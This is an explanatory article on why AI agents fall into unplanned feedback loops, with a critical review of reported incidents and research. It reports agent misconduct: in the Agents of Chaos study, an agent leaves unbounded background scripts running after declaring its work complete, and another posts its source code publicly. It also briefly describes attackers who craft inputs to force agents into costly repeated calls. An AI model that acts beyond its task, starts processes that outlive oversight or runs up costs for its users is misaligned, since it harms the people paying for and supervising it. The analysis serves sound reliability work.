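# Unplanned feedback loops between AI agents: how they start, why they go unnoticed and what stops them

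## What counts as an unplanned loop between AI agents?

An unplanned feedback loop between AI agents occurs when two or more agents keep triggering each other's actions in a way no designer specified. They may keep answering each other's messages, undoing each other's changes to a file or multiplying each other's requests. Such a loop requires agents, in a fairly specific sense of the word, and a route by which one agent's output comes back to it through another. It can form even when every part works correctly and no one intends harm.

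### How an agent works, and how agents connect

An agent is a program in which a language model (a system that takes in and produces text) chooses actions, uses tools and receives the results over many steps. A tool is anything the surrounding program can run at the model's request, such as a web search or a computer command. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts agents with traditional workflows. In a workflow, a programmer's code fixes the order of the steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

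OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the original prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Anthropic says that in its own version of the cycle, a quick question about which files a folder holds might take two or three turns, while a request to reorganise a program's login code and update the tests can chain dozens of tool calls.

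So the model's output normally determines when the work ends. The text sent to the model also grows as the work proceeds because, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for its Copilot tool, each call to the model includes the full conversation history, with every earlier tool call and result. Providers measure and bill this text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call.

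In a multi-agent system, several agents use each other's outputs as inputs. Such systems are now ordinary products. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on how to keep parallel agents from interfering with each other, lists teams of sub-agents in Claude Code, background agents in Codex and Cursor, and Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job.

The simplest connection between two agents is a message, which is text that one agent writes and that is added to the other's prompt. A handoff transfers the task or the conversation itself, so the receiving agent continues where the sender stopped. Failed handoffs are among the problems that practitioners have reported in open-source projects. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 22.0% of the reported problems as orchestration and execution, a group that also includes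 steps that run in the wrong order (one user's chain of agents stopped after the first) and instructions that get lost on the way. The study attributes most of these problems to weak coordination between agents rather than to the limitations of individual agents.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for borrowing methods from database engineering, separates what only the agent can change directly, such as its context window, from the shared environment, which any agent can change. The environment includes files, calendars and ticket queues. Because a model takes a while to produce its next action, the environment may change between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it acts. *CoAgent* cites an audit of more than 200 traces (linked records of all the calls and messages that follow from one request) that attributed over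 a third of all failures to misalignment between agents, including cases where agents worked on the same resource unaware of each other. That figure covers many kinds of failure, not only loops.

A schedule can also be part of what connects the agents. Suppose a scheduler runs one agent every morning at seven to process anything new in a folder, and a second agent runs every night to process what the first left there. If the second agent saves its results in the same folder, the two form a loop that takes a day to complete, even though neither ever sends the other a message.

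### Iteration, livelock, runaway loops and deadlock

The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. In a loop between agents, one agent's action changes what another sees, the other agent responds, and that response changes what the first agent sees next.

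Many loops between AI agents are planned. For example, a writing agent drafts a manual and a reviewing agent finds eight faults in it, then three in the second draft, then none, and the exchange ends. This loop is useful, and it dies down because each pass leaves less to do. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends this kind of pairing when the evaluator can apply clear, measurable criteria consistently, such as when it checks technical documentation against the code it describes. It advises against the pairing when the criteria are too subjective to apply consistently.

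In a livelock, every agent keeps acting but the task makes no progress. For example, two agents might maintain the same spreadsheet, one with instructions to write dates with the day first and the other with the month first. Each converts the column whenever it runs, and each conversion succeeds. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis about robots that move goods, calls this sort of back-and-forth "oscillation" and treats it as one of several kinds of livelock. Agents can also produce something new on every pass without advancing the task.

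A runaway loop is a feedback loop in which each pass produces more messages, cost or force than the last. For example, a research agent might open a ticket for every question it cannot settle, and a support agent's answer to each ticket might raise two more questions. One ticket leads to two, then four, and the tenth pass produces 1,024 new tickets. The line between a runaway loop and livelock is not perfectly sharp. When two agents swap one message at a time, each exchange may still cost a little more than the last because the history they send to the model keeps getting longer.

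In a deadlock, agents wait for each other and none acts. For example, one coding agent has locked the database file and is waiting for the test file, while another has locked the test file and is waiting for the database file. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that compete for shared resources, describes this as a circular wait that does not resolve, and gives two classical solutions. Either every agent picks up resources in one fixed order, or one agent reverses the order in which it picks them up. A deadlock is related to a feedback loop but is not strictly one, because nothing circulates. It can easily turn into a livelock, though. If the waiting agents each ask the model once a minute whether the other file is free, they are acting again, and each query costs money.

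### An analyst and a checker

An invented example shows how iteration can become livelock. An online shop wants a one-page note on why customers returned more goods in September. An analyst agent must write the note from the shop's data and revise it until it has dealt with every point a checking agent raises. The checking agent must compare the current note with the data, list whatever is inaccurate, unsupported or unclear, and approve the note when it has nothing to list. It sees the data and the latest version, but no earlier ones.

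In message 1, the analyst drafts a note saying that returns rose 18%, mainly because of wrong sizes. In message 2, the checker does its job by pointing out that 18% is the August figure and that September's is 12%. In message 3, the analyst corrects the figure and adds a sentence attributing half of the increase to wrong sizes. In message 4, the checker confirms the 12% but reasonably objects that "half" is based only on customers who gave a reason for their return, and asks for the note to say so. In message 5, the analyst adds two sentences about the missing reasons. In message 6, the checker says these two sentences bury the main finding and asks for a shorter, clearer paragraph.

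The obvious way to shorten the paragraph is to cut the two sentences. If the analyst does that in message 7, the checker will find an unqualified "half", and message 8 will repeat message 4 in different words. The two agents can then repeat this cycle for as long as someone pays for the calls.

The analyst's first draft contained a wrong figure. After that, it is hard to find an error in any message, and a careful human editor might have sent any of the checker's three. Message 6 looks like the same kind of message as message 4. Only the repetition shows that the exchange has stopped making progress, and seeing it requires reading several messages together. A crude progress measure (a quantity that must change if the task is advancing) would have helped a little. For example, the number of wrong figures in the note falls from one to zero by message 3 and stays there, but this measure would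 have missed the improvement that message 5 arguably made.

If message 7 fit the qualification into half a sentence, the checker might approve. Whether the pair converges, and so how much the run costs, depends on how a model happens to phrase one paragraph. Anthropic warns about similar expensive loops, in which the evaluator keeps finding minor issues and the generator keeps tweaking long after quality has leveled off. The company says it has worked with dozens of teams that build agents, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

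The shop's two agents stop only when the checker approves the note, and a model produces that approval. An effective bound would be a limit that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on a model's output. For example, the program could stop after five reviews and send the note to a person. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent source code, defines an infinite agentic loop partly by the absence of such a bound. Livelock concerns the task, not the code. If the shop had set its limit at fifty reviews, the program would have been bounded, but the agents could still have spent more than forty of those reviews moving the same two sentences in and out of the note.

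### What "unplanned" means

The analyst is instructed to answer objections and the checker to raise them. Neither is told to continue forever, and the endless exchange arises only when they work together. If the shop had tested them separately, giving the analyst a list of objections and the checker a pile of faulty notes, both would have passed.

The word "unplanned" covers two different situations. In the shop, a designer created the circuit on purpose but did not foresee that it might not end. With the two agents that share a folder, possibly nobody designed a circuit. One team may have set up the morning job and another the night job, and the loop formed when both jobs used the same folder. The second situation seems harder to prevent, because nobody may have read both sets of instructions.

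None of this is unique to language models. Mogul (2006) observed in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that complex software systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from the behaviour of their components, and that such systems are hard to debug and manage. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, makes the same point about agents built on language models: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The shop example shows that this principle holds for loops, but we can't infer from either statement how common the loops are.

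An unplanned loop can still be foreseeable. Most software frameworks for building agents let developers cap the number of steps, and Hou and colleagues note that the documentation for one of them, LangChain, warns that disabling its cap may cause infinite loops. The people who build these tools expect loops in general, but they cannot know which agents a customer will connect or what instructions those agents will have.

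### Retries and attacks

An agent can get stuck in a loop without a partner. It calls a tool, the tool returns an error, the error goes into the prompt, and the model requests the same call again. The loop runs through the tool and the agent's own history. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) looked for this in seven models, all now old, and classed an episode as livelock if repeated tool calls met a set criterion. GPT-4o met the criterion in both dilemma scenarios and in a malicious one, but not on a legitimate control task. Llama 3.1 met it even on the control task, and three of the seven models never met it. The malicious scenario and the control task had only one episode per model, so the results show that a lone agent can get stuck, but not how often.

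A single agent's retry loop is usually easier to repair than a loop between agents, since one owner has the whole loop in one program. In one project that Hou and colleagues examined, the code asks a model for a plan, discards the error if it cannot read the answer, and asks again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The owner can fix that in a line or two of code. A loop between agents may have no faulty line to fix, because each program is correct by itself.

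Loops that an attacker induces differ from accidental ones in how they start. Hou and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot change the code or its settings but can send the agent ordinary inputs, such as a document, a web address or a bug report. The attacker words these inputs so that the agent keeps repeating tool calls, retries or calls to sub-agents. The victim's bill grows, and the service may become unavailable to others. Some of these loops could also start by accident. For example, a supplier's document with two contradictory totals might keep the shop's checker busy whether the supplier was malicious or careless.

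This is the main reason the three kinds of loop share some remedies. A counter that halts the calls at a limit works regardless of why they repeat. The 68 failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed include 17 unbounded retries, 16 unbounded sequences of tool calls and 14 conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The study reports that all 68 lacked a strong bound, which is unsurprising because the reviewers confirmed a case only if no strong bound covered the repeated path. Still, the cases show that very different code can share this flaw, and that a limit in the right place would have cut off each loop.

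A loop between agents needs a limit in a different place from a loop within one agent. Capping a lone agent's steps is enough to stop it from looping on its own. But Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on the turns inside one agent's call does not generally cover a larger cycle in which a second agent evaluates the result and sends it back. If the shop's analyst and checker each get twenty steps per message, the count restarts with every message, so they can keep passing the note back and forth while both stay far below their limits. An attacker who learns the limit can also send many requests that each stop just short of it.

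## Which cases are documented, and how far can they be trusted?

People who discuss loops between agents often cite two cases: a $47,000 bill in 2025 and a conversation in February 2026 that supposedly lasted at least nine days. Neither is very reliable as usually told. The only original source for the bill is the firm that says it paid it, and the figures are inconsistent. The researchers who reported the nine-day conversation have since revised its length to about an hour. Some other cases are better documented, but in most of them someone started the loop deliberately or only one agent took part.

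### The $47,000 bill

GetOnStack, a software firm, ran four agents that helped users research market data. The fullest summary of the case is ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), part of a series in which ZenML, also a software company, summarises other firms' experiences with language models. The agents sent messages directly to each other, and the system worked in development and at first in production. Then one agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and they continued this exchange for eleven days before the team noticed. The total cost was $47,000.

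According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the story began as a first-person post on the blogging site Medium, and the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. A condensed version survives as *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, under the name of a Tsinghua University data centre, Data Party THU. It keeps the first person and gives the same total and the same eleven days. All these versions descend from one post, so their agreement does not make the story more likely to be true.

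ZenML's weekly bills don't add up to $47,000. It lists $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 for the four weeks, which total $25,658, a little over half. The other $21,342 might come from a fifth week, other services or the engineers' time, but ZenML describes the $47,000 as the cost over four weeks, and Anhaia describes it as money spent on model calls. If the weekly figures are running totals, the gap is bigger, because the total is then $18,400.

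The eleven days don't fit the weekly bills very well either. If the team stopped the loop on the last day of week 4, it began on the fourth day of week 3 and could not have caused the sevenfold increase in the bill between weeks 1 and 2. If the loop began in week 2, it ended by the third day of week 4, so nearly all of that week's $18,400 has to fall within three days. Rapid growth in users or several loops that started at different times could reconcile the figures, but neither appears in the summaries.

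The weekly bill of $18,400 would be easier to explain if many conversations had been looping at once than if a single pair of agents had been. Two agents in one conversation take turns, so only one of them calls the model at any moment. If each call takes ten seconds, the pair makes about 60,000 calls in a week, and each call would have to cost roughly 30 cents. Anhaia lists a price of $3 per million input tokens for one widely used model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, 30 cents pays for about 100,000 tokens, so every call would have to include about as much text as a novel. That is possible when the conversation history is very long, and with a more expensive model, less text would cost the same amount.

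Later versions of the story contain details that may not have come from the firm. Anhaia notes that the Medium post mentions only four agents, while Tech Startups assigns them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. In Anhaia's version, the verifier keeps asking the analyser to clarify "section 3.2" in nearly the same words, and the team learns of the problem from its monthly invoice. In ZenML's summary, which doesn't mention section 3.2, the team finds and stops the process during the fourth week. The repeated request matters because Anhaia uses it to argue that a simple check for duplicates would have caught the loop on its second pass. That check might have missed the loop if the agents phrased each request differently.

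GetOnStack also had a reason to make the loss sound large. The firm says it spent six weeks after the incident writing about 3,500 lines of code for monitoring, cost limits and other safeguards. It then began developing a platform to provide these safeguards to other companies, and the post invited readers to join a private trial with 50 teams. ZenML warns that the story doubles as a product pitch and that the claims about the platform lack independent validation. It adds that ordinary engineering practice, such as spending limits and timeouts, could have prevented many of the problems described.

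None of these accounts includes an invoice, a log or a statement from the model's provider. Anhaia insists that the number is real but offers no document, and the article ends by recommending a guidebook on agents. A firm that builds a product out of its own mistake may still be describing that mistake honestly, and the basic mechanism is believable. The case can reasonably illustrate how two agents get stuck, but it isn't good evidence of how long such loops last or what they cost.

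### The conversation that lasted nine days, or one hour

The second case comes from a university-led study with published logs, so outsiders can check much more of it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage, control of their own virtual machines and access to the chat platform Discord. They invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and scheduled tasks. The study's fourth case study concerns loops and involves two agents, Ash and Flux, which had the same owner and used the same model, Kimi K2.5.

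A false alarm prompted this case study. The agents Ash and Flux were replying to each other on Discord, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. They were not in an endless loop, because a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The owner apparently couldn't tell the difference, which is a reason for caution about any report of a loop that relies only on someone having watched it. The researchers then made four attempts to produce a real loop. In each, the requests came from a participant who had no authority over the agents.

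In the first attempt, the participant asked Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, then reported that the files were stable and stopped.

The second attempt used a task with no natural end. The participant asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then to monitor the same file, so that each check would change the file. Ash wrote two scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, started both in the background and said the setup was complete. Ash itself did not loop, but neither script had a stopping condition. When the participant asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources, conflicts over the files and the difficulty of shutting everything down later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build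 a version that could handle more files.

Those scripts are ordinary programs that don't need a language model once they are running, so strictly speaking they are not a loop between agents. But they may last longer than any conversation, because the agent that started them has already reported success and moved on. A limit on the agent's own steps would not affect them.

For the third attempt, the participant made the harmless-sounding request that Ash contact Flux and compare notes on recent projects. Flux's own Discord messages came back to it tagged with its user ID, and it took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash wrote an accurate diagnosis of the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange. This is perhaps the closest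 of the four to an accidental loop. The participant hoped for a loop, but nothing in the request told the agents to keep talking, and the trouble arose because Flux's own output returned to it as input.

In the fourth attempt, the participant told both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other had to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. This created a loop by design, since every reply included a question for the other agent to answer. The agents started with a question about how agents should coordinate and went on to design a coordination protocol together. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

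Two versions of the study give different durations for the exchange. In the preprint of 23 February 2026, Shapira and colleagues reported that it ran for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and continued until the owner intervened. Press accounts have repeated the nine-day figure. The web edition has almost the same text, but there Shapira and colleagues put the exchange at about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The web edition gives no token count.

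The paper's nine-day account came first, and the one-hour account replaced it after a check against the agents' logs. In an email of 22 February, reproduced on the project's home page (Shapira, 2026), Wendler, a co-author and the owner of Ash and Flux, proposed having an AI coding tool compare each case study with the logs to make sure that the team reported accurately. The tool, Claude Code, received the paper's text and the logs for five of the agents and produced the website from them in about eight hours, under Wendler's direction. A further page, Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions*, lists corrections from this proofreading and has a category for claims in the paper that the logs contradict.

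The source of the nine-day figure is less clear. The home page gives 17 February as the end of the study, exactly nine days after the relay began. The first draft may have counted from the start of the conversation to the end of the study, assuming that the conversation was still going. Flux's indefinite job for checking messages could have encouraged that assumption. This is a guess, but the token count also suggests that the conversation was shorter. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens is fewer than 7,000 a day, or about 5,000 words, which is very little for two agents that are supposed to answer every message. At the prices Anhaia lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole exchange would have cost less than a dollar.

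The corrected account also has weak points. An AI tool did much of the cross-checking, though Wendler reviewed its work section by section. According to the web edition, scheduled jobs on OpenClaw often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the relay, so a software fault, rather than the agents, might have ended the conversation. The web edition does link its statement that the agents stopped the jobs to the relevant log, and the logs are public. But it does not make clear whether the job that Flux created to check for messages indefinitely was among those that stopped. The home page also still lists the case under the misleading title "The Infinite Loop", although the description below it says the loop lasted an hour and ended by itself.

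Even with the right duration, the case supports only limited conclusions. The researchers wanted to find out whether certain failures could happen, and they say they did not try to estimate failure rates. They gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines and let strangers talk to them, both of which go against the OpenClaw developers' recommendations. They also conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources, but they give no measurements. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first attempt, which ended cleanly after about three minutes.

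The same study contains a smaller, accidental case. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered. The instruction didn't define when a message was finished with. The owners first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Getting this simple instruction right took several days. Only one agent was looping, but if the recipient had also been an agent answering its email, each unnecessary reply could have set off another.

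### Six hours in May 2026

A loop between a supervising agent and its workers used far more tokens than the relay on Discord. Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* is a first-hand account by the team that ran the system. The team had a rule that whenever a worker reported progress, the supervisor should acknowledge the report and immediately assign the next small step. On 9 May 2026 the supervisor followed this rule with no stopping condition, so each report triggered a new assignment, which eventually produced another report.

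Mumega could date the loop unusually precisely from the files the agents left behind. The first file in the chain appeared at 05:32:36 and the last at 11:38:15, a little over six hours later. In between, the system worked through 88 numbered steps, about one every four minutes. Mumega puts the total at roughly 1.191 billion tokens. Codex used about one billion of them, and a system called Loom used the rest.

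That is about 13.5 million tokens for each step, far more than any agent could write in four minutes. The figure is plausible if most of it is old text that the agents sent again with every call. With 200,000 tokens of history, a step of 13.5 million tokens requires about 68 calls, or roughly one every four seconds, which is fast but possible, particularly if several calls ran at once. Such a total depends more on the number of calls and the length of the histories than on how much the agents produced.

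Mumega's total also helps in judging the GetOnStack story. At $3 per million tokens, 1.191 billion tokens would cost about $3,600, and possibly much less, because providers often charge a lower rate for text they have recently processed. At the full rate, a bill of $47,000 would require almost 16 billion tokens, about thirteen times as many as Mumega counted. That is not impossible, since GetOnStack's loop had eleven days to Mumega's six hours, but it would mean that a pair of agents exchanging requests for clarification used tokens about a third as fast as a system working on code at full speed.

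Mumega is the only source for its own case, just as GetOnStack is for the $47,000 figure. The token figures are rounded readings from the tools' own counters, but the account gives exact times and numbered steps that are consistent with each other. The case also shows how an unplanned loop differs from a careless one. The supervisor was sensibly told to respond quickly and keep the steps small, but it had no way to conclude that nothing was left worth assigning.

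### Shopkeepers, labels and large bills

Anthropic has described a milder loop. In the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which its Claude models ran small shops, one agent acted as shopkeeper and another as its chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted from business to transcendence. The account is more credible because Anthropic was reporting an embarrassing fault in its own product. But the account gives no message count or cost, so we can't tell much from it about how serious the problem was.

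Bots that manage public code repositories can get stuck reversing each other's changes. One adds a label to a bug report, another removes it, and the first adds it again. The hosting site normally records the time of each change and the account that made it, so anyone can count the repetitions. But the record may not show whether a language model or an ordinary script made each change. Two badly configured scripts can produce the same loop, and scripts did so long before anyone built agents.

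A large bill is not enough to show that agents were in a loop with each other. InfoQ (2026) traces a $14,000 incident involving cloud services to permanent access keys that someone had left on a rented server, and the DN42 incident to a single credential that let its holder order computing power without a spending limit. In cases like these, most of the money goes on the machines an agent rents, not on messages between agents. An agent can run up such a bill with one bad decision if it orders an expensive enough machine and nobody switches it off.

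Secondhand accounts attribute a similar-sounding case to a 2026 report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant. A single accounting agent reportedly made over 15,000 calls and ran up a bill of about $50,000. That would be around $3.30 per call, roughly eleven times the 30 cents estimated for GetOnStack's agents, so either the calls were extraordinarily large or the bill included other charges. Some people quote this case alongside the $47,000 story as a second example of agents trapping each other, but it belongs with the retry loops because only one agent was involved.

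### How common are these loops?

We can't tell from a few striking cases how often loops happen. The most often cited figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues. They examined 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent software frameworks and sorted the failures into fourteen types, a classification known as MAST. Repeating steps already completed made up 15.7% of the failures, and not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%. Shapira and colleagues cite the same work for its examples of circular exchanges and of spirals that consume tokens.

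The two percentages are shares of all the failures the researchers recorded, with the fourteen types adding up to 100%. Out of 1,000 failures, 157 would be repeated steps, but those might be spread over 157 runs or concentrated in 40, since one run can fail in several ways. The figures therefore don't show that 15.7% of multi-agent runs contain a loop, and the sum of the two, 28.1%, isn't a share of runs either.

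Neither category requires two agents. An agent that runs the same search twice has repeated a step, and so has one that rewrites a finished file because it lost track of its earlier work. Some repetitions are harmless and end after one extra pass. But a loop in which the agents produce something new each time, as Mumega's did, might not count as repetition.

The traces also come from benchmark tasks, such as programming and mathematics problems, and from older models such as GPT-4o. These tasks have clear goals and usually finish within minutes or hours. The loops that worry companies arise in systems that run unattended for days, constantly receive new work and share files with agents that other teams set up. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but companies now give them longer tasks and more agents to work with, so it isn't clear whether the share of runs that loop has risen or fallen.

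Neither the individual cases nor the newer research shows what share of deployed systems get into a loop in a given month or year, which is the figure the owner of such a system would most want. Hou and colleagues' 68 confirmed failures are places in public source code where a loop could run without a limit, and a program can contain such a place for years without getting stuck there. The study of problems in open-source multi-agent projects counts what developers chose to report.

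The cases that become public are probably not typical. A team that loses a few dollars to two agents messaging each other fixes the problem and tells no one, while a loss of thousands makes a good blog post, especially for a firm with a remedy to sell. That would make loops look rarer and more expensive than they are. False alarms can make loops look more common, as the one with Ash and Flux would have done if an owner had reported it as a loop that same evening.

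## Why do two agents keep answering each other?

Two agents keep answering each other mainly because the program that connects them calls a model whenever a message arrives, and the model has to return some text. The program then delivers that text to the other agent as a new message, whether or not it contains anything useful. The agents' roles and the growing conversation history can make another reply even more likely. But when experimenters gave the agents a way to end the conversation, the agents usually ended it fairly quickly.

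### Every message gets a reply

When one person thanks another by email, the exchange usually ends there, because the recipient can read the message and not reply. A simple agent program doesn't have that option. It adds the thank-you to the receiving agent's prompt and calls the model, as it would for a new task, and the model produces a reply. Even if the reply is "Nothing to add", the program forwards it unless a programmer has written a rule for recognising it. An agent can also trigger itself, as Flux did when it responded to its own Discord messages.

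*MARG* (2024) describes the simplest form of the problem, in a system of agents that review scientific papers. A leader agent sends messages to a group of workers, and the program adds all their replies to the leader's history before it calls the leader's model again. Sometimes the agents kept talking after they had finished the review. The leader thanked the workers, the workers told the leader it was welcome, and the leader thanked them for their responses. The paper calls this a "loop of unending pleasantries" and reports that the messages typically ended up identical.

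A much more capable model has done something similar in more elaborate language. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, includes excerpts from a conversation in which two copies try to say goodbye. One copy promises not to reply if another symbol comes. The other thanks it, adds a handshake emoji and agrees to stop. The next message in the excerpt is a turtle emoji. The experiment connected the copies for 30 turns, so neither could stop replying. Some earlier models sent each other blank space, which was about as close to silence as they could get.

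Some programs do let an agent say nothing. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw, the program behind the Discord agents, wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code, which the program discards. *Allen* (2025), a paper on a framework for multi-agent systems, describes a flag on every message that shows whether the sender needs an answer. If so, the program gives the recipient a step for writing one; otherwise, the recipient only processes the message.

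These options help only when the models use them. In Allen, the sending agent sets the flag that marks a message as needing a reply, and according to the paper, two agents that keep setting it will keep extending the dialogue. A model that ends every message with a polite question would presumably set it every time. The decision to stop is still model output, like the approval the online shop's analyst was waiting for.

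### There is always something left to say

Designers often give two agents complementary roles, so that one asks and the other supplies. *CAMEL* (2023), which describes an early framework for conversations between agents, writes this arrangement as equations. Let M(t) be all the messages after round t. The first agent, U, produces the next instruction from those messages, and the second agent, A, produces a solution from the messages and the instruction:

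I(t+1) = U(M(t))
S(t+1) = A(M(t), I(t+1))

The program adds the instruction and the solution to the messages and starts the next round. In one of the paper's examples, U tells A to install programming libraries for a stock-trading project so that U can then give an instruction that uses them. U always returns an instruction, so A always has something to solve, and a competent solution gives U more to build on. The equations don't include a last round, so the programmer has to add a separate rule for stopping.

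The shop's checker, Mumega's supervisor and the two relays on Discord all had roles like U's, and an agent in such a role can nearly always find another fault to list, step to assign or question to ask. A better model might make this worse, because it can find smaller faults. It might also be better at recognising when a fault is too small to mention, if its instructions allow for that.

The conversation history also makes another reply more likely. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text it has received. If all forty messages in the history drew an answer, the obvious continuation is another answer. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models tended to repeat preceding sentences and became more likely to do so as they went on. That research mostly concerns repetition within a single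 output. It seems reasonable to expect a similar effect on whether an agent replies at all, but this is an extrapolation.

Developers have since removed much of this repetition. Shapira and colleagues note that newer models often avoid it, but that researchers have found other kinds of loop in models that reason at length before answering. These include circular reasoning and repeatedly trying an easy action when the correct one is harder.

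A long history encourages another reply, but shortening it can also prolong the exchange by removing the evidence that no reply is needed. Many programs shorten the history because a long conversation eventually fills the context window. They typically replace the older messages with a summary. OpenClaw first prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files, but the model has to judge what is important, and a point that the agents settled thirty messages ago may no longer seem important. In the shop, a summary might keep the statement that wrong sizes explain half of the increase in returns but omit that the checker had objected to it and later accepted a qualified version. The checker would then raise the same objection again.

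### How an exchange can go on forever

How long an exchange lasts depends heavily on whether the agents become less likely to stop as they go on. Suppose, as an invented example, that every message has the same 0.05 probability of ending the exchange. The average exchange then lasts 1/0.05 = 20 messages. Some last much longer, but all end eventually, with only about 8% still going after 50 messages and 0.6% after 100.

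Now suppose that the probability shrinks by a tenth with each message, because the growing history makes another reply a little more likely. It starts at 0.05, then falls to 0.045, 0.0405 and so on. The probability that the exchange never ends is the product of the probabilities of continuing at each message:

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.045) × (1 − 0.0405) × (1 − 0.03645) × … ≈ 0.60

So about 60% of exchanges never end. The product stays well above zero because the infinite series of stopping probabilities sums to only 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. When a probability p is small, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so the product is close to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Multiplying the exact terms gives 0.602.

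The two cases look almost the same at first. After five messages, 77% of exchanges are still going if the probability of stopping is constant and 81% if it shrinks, so a developer who watched ten exchanges for that long would expect about two to end in either case. By message 20, the figures are 36% and 64%. When the probability shrinks, about nine in ten of the exchanges that ever end do so within the first 20 messages, so a developer who looked only at completed exchanges would conclude that exchanges are short.

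More generally, if no single message is certain to end the exchange, the exchange is certain to end eventually only if the stopping probabilities add up to infinity. They do if the probability never falls below some fixed level, such as 1%. They also do if it falls slowly enough, for instance if it is 0.05 for the first message, 0.05/2 for the second, 0.05/3 for the third and so on. In that example, though, nearly half of the exchanges would still be running after a million messages.

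Real agents may not show the steady decline assumed here. If each pass leaves less to do, as in a productive review, the probability of stopping rises with each message. Agents could also follow both patterns in one conversation, with a good chance of stopping when the task is complete and a shrinking chance if they continue past that point. MARG's leader and workers seem to have done this. I expect this is common, but the experiments on conversations between models mostly measured other things.

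### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Those experiments bear on whether the content of a conversation settles into a pattern and whether the agents fail to stop. Either can happen without the other. Mumega's agents failed to stop but kept producing new work, and two agents could drift to the same topic every time they talked and still say goodbye after ten messages. Most of the experiments fix the number of turns in advance, so they can test only whether the content settles into a pattern.

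The best-known tests are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). The company connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the interactions, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence, and then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty space in place of sentences. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" state. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 uses of a spiral emoji.

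In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed this course. This is a first-hand account of the same tests, so it doesn't add a second set of results. Ko and Geiping (2026) overstate the 90% figure in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, where they write that more than 90% of the conversations went through every phase and ended in symbols. Anthropic gives that range only for the talk about consciousness, and says "most" for the spiritual themes.

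An open-ended prompt made the pattern more likely, but it also occurred when Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role. In automated safety tests of this kind, the model reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, from the blogger Scott Alexander. If a model tends slightly towards warmth, each copy makes its reply slightly warmer than the message it received, and the effect compounds over many turns. They add that researchers still understand the phenomenon poorly.

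Anthropic has since repeated the tests on newer models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards, but other repetitive endings replaced it. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended by exchanging single emojis in 66% of conversations, and copies of Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. With Claude Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. In some conversations, the models began by inventing a small task, but they dropped it within a few turns.

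Two copies of a newer model with no task also tend to drift into repetition, but not in the particular form seen in 2025. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations with human users earlier than they expect, but that tendency is evidently not enough to end an exchange when the program keeps prompting it for another turn.

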